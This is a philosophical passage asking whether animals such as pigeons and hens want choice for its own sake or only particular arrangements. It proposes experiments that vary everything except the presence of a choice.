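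Scanning people before and after long training in which choosing earns no extra money would help show whether the brain responds to choice itself or to choice as a signal for money, because a response to a signal for money should fade. On the dispositional theory, such scans would matter only as evidence of what people expected. Someone who kept going out of their way to choose, knowing that they gained nothing by it, would on that theory want choice for its own sake, whatever the scans showed.

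### Wanting choice without a concept of it

A pigeon might want a choice even though it presumably doesn't think of two lit keys as "a choice", because an animal can want something without being able to describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an owl that wants a vole. Catching and eating the vole would satisfy the owl's desire, but merely owning one wouldn't. We can ask in the same way what would satisfy the pigeon.

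That is harder to answer for choice than for voles, because choices don't look alike. A cat that insists on an open door and then stays inside may want the option of going out, or may just want that door open. If it also wanted a second bed it never slept in and a second bowl it never ate from, it would be more likely to like options in general, though it might still like each thing separately.

To want choice for its own sake, an animal must at least be able to tell situations with a choice from situations without one. Goldsmith's hens could do this with keys, but they might have learned to like a particular arrangement of lights rather than choice itself. Catania and Sagvolden showed their pigeons matched displays, which only partly ruled out this explanation.

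A stronger test would change everything except the choice. Once pigeons preferred the free option with keys, the tester could offer two corridors, one leading to two dishes of grain and the other to a single dish holding just as much. The next version could use perches, or levers the birds press with their feet. In each version, the birds would try both options a few times before choosing. If they needed hundreds of trials to develop a preference in each new version, they would probably be learning to like each arrangement separately. If they took the free option almost at once every time, they would have to be responding to something all the versions share, such as having more than one action available.
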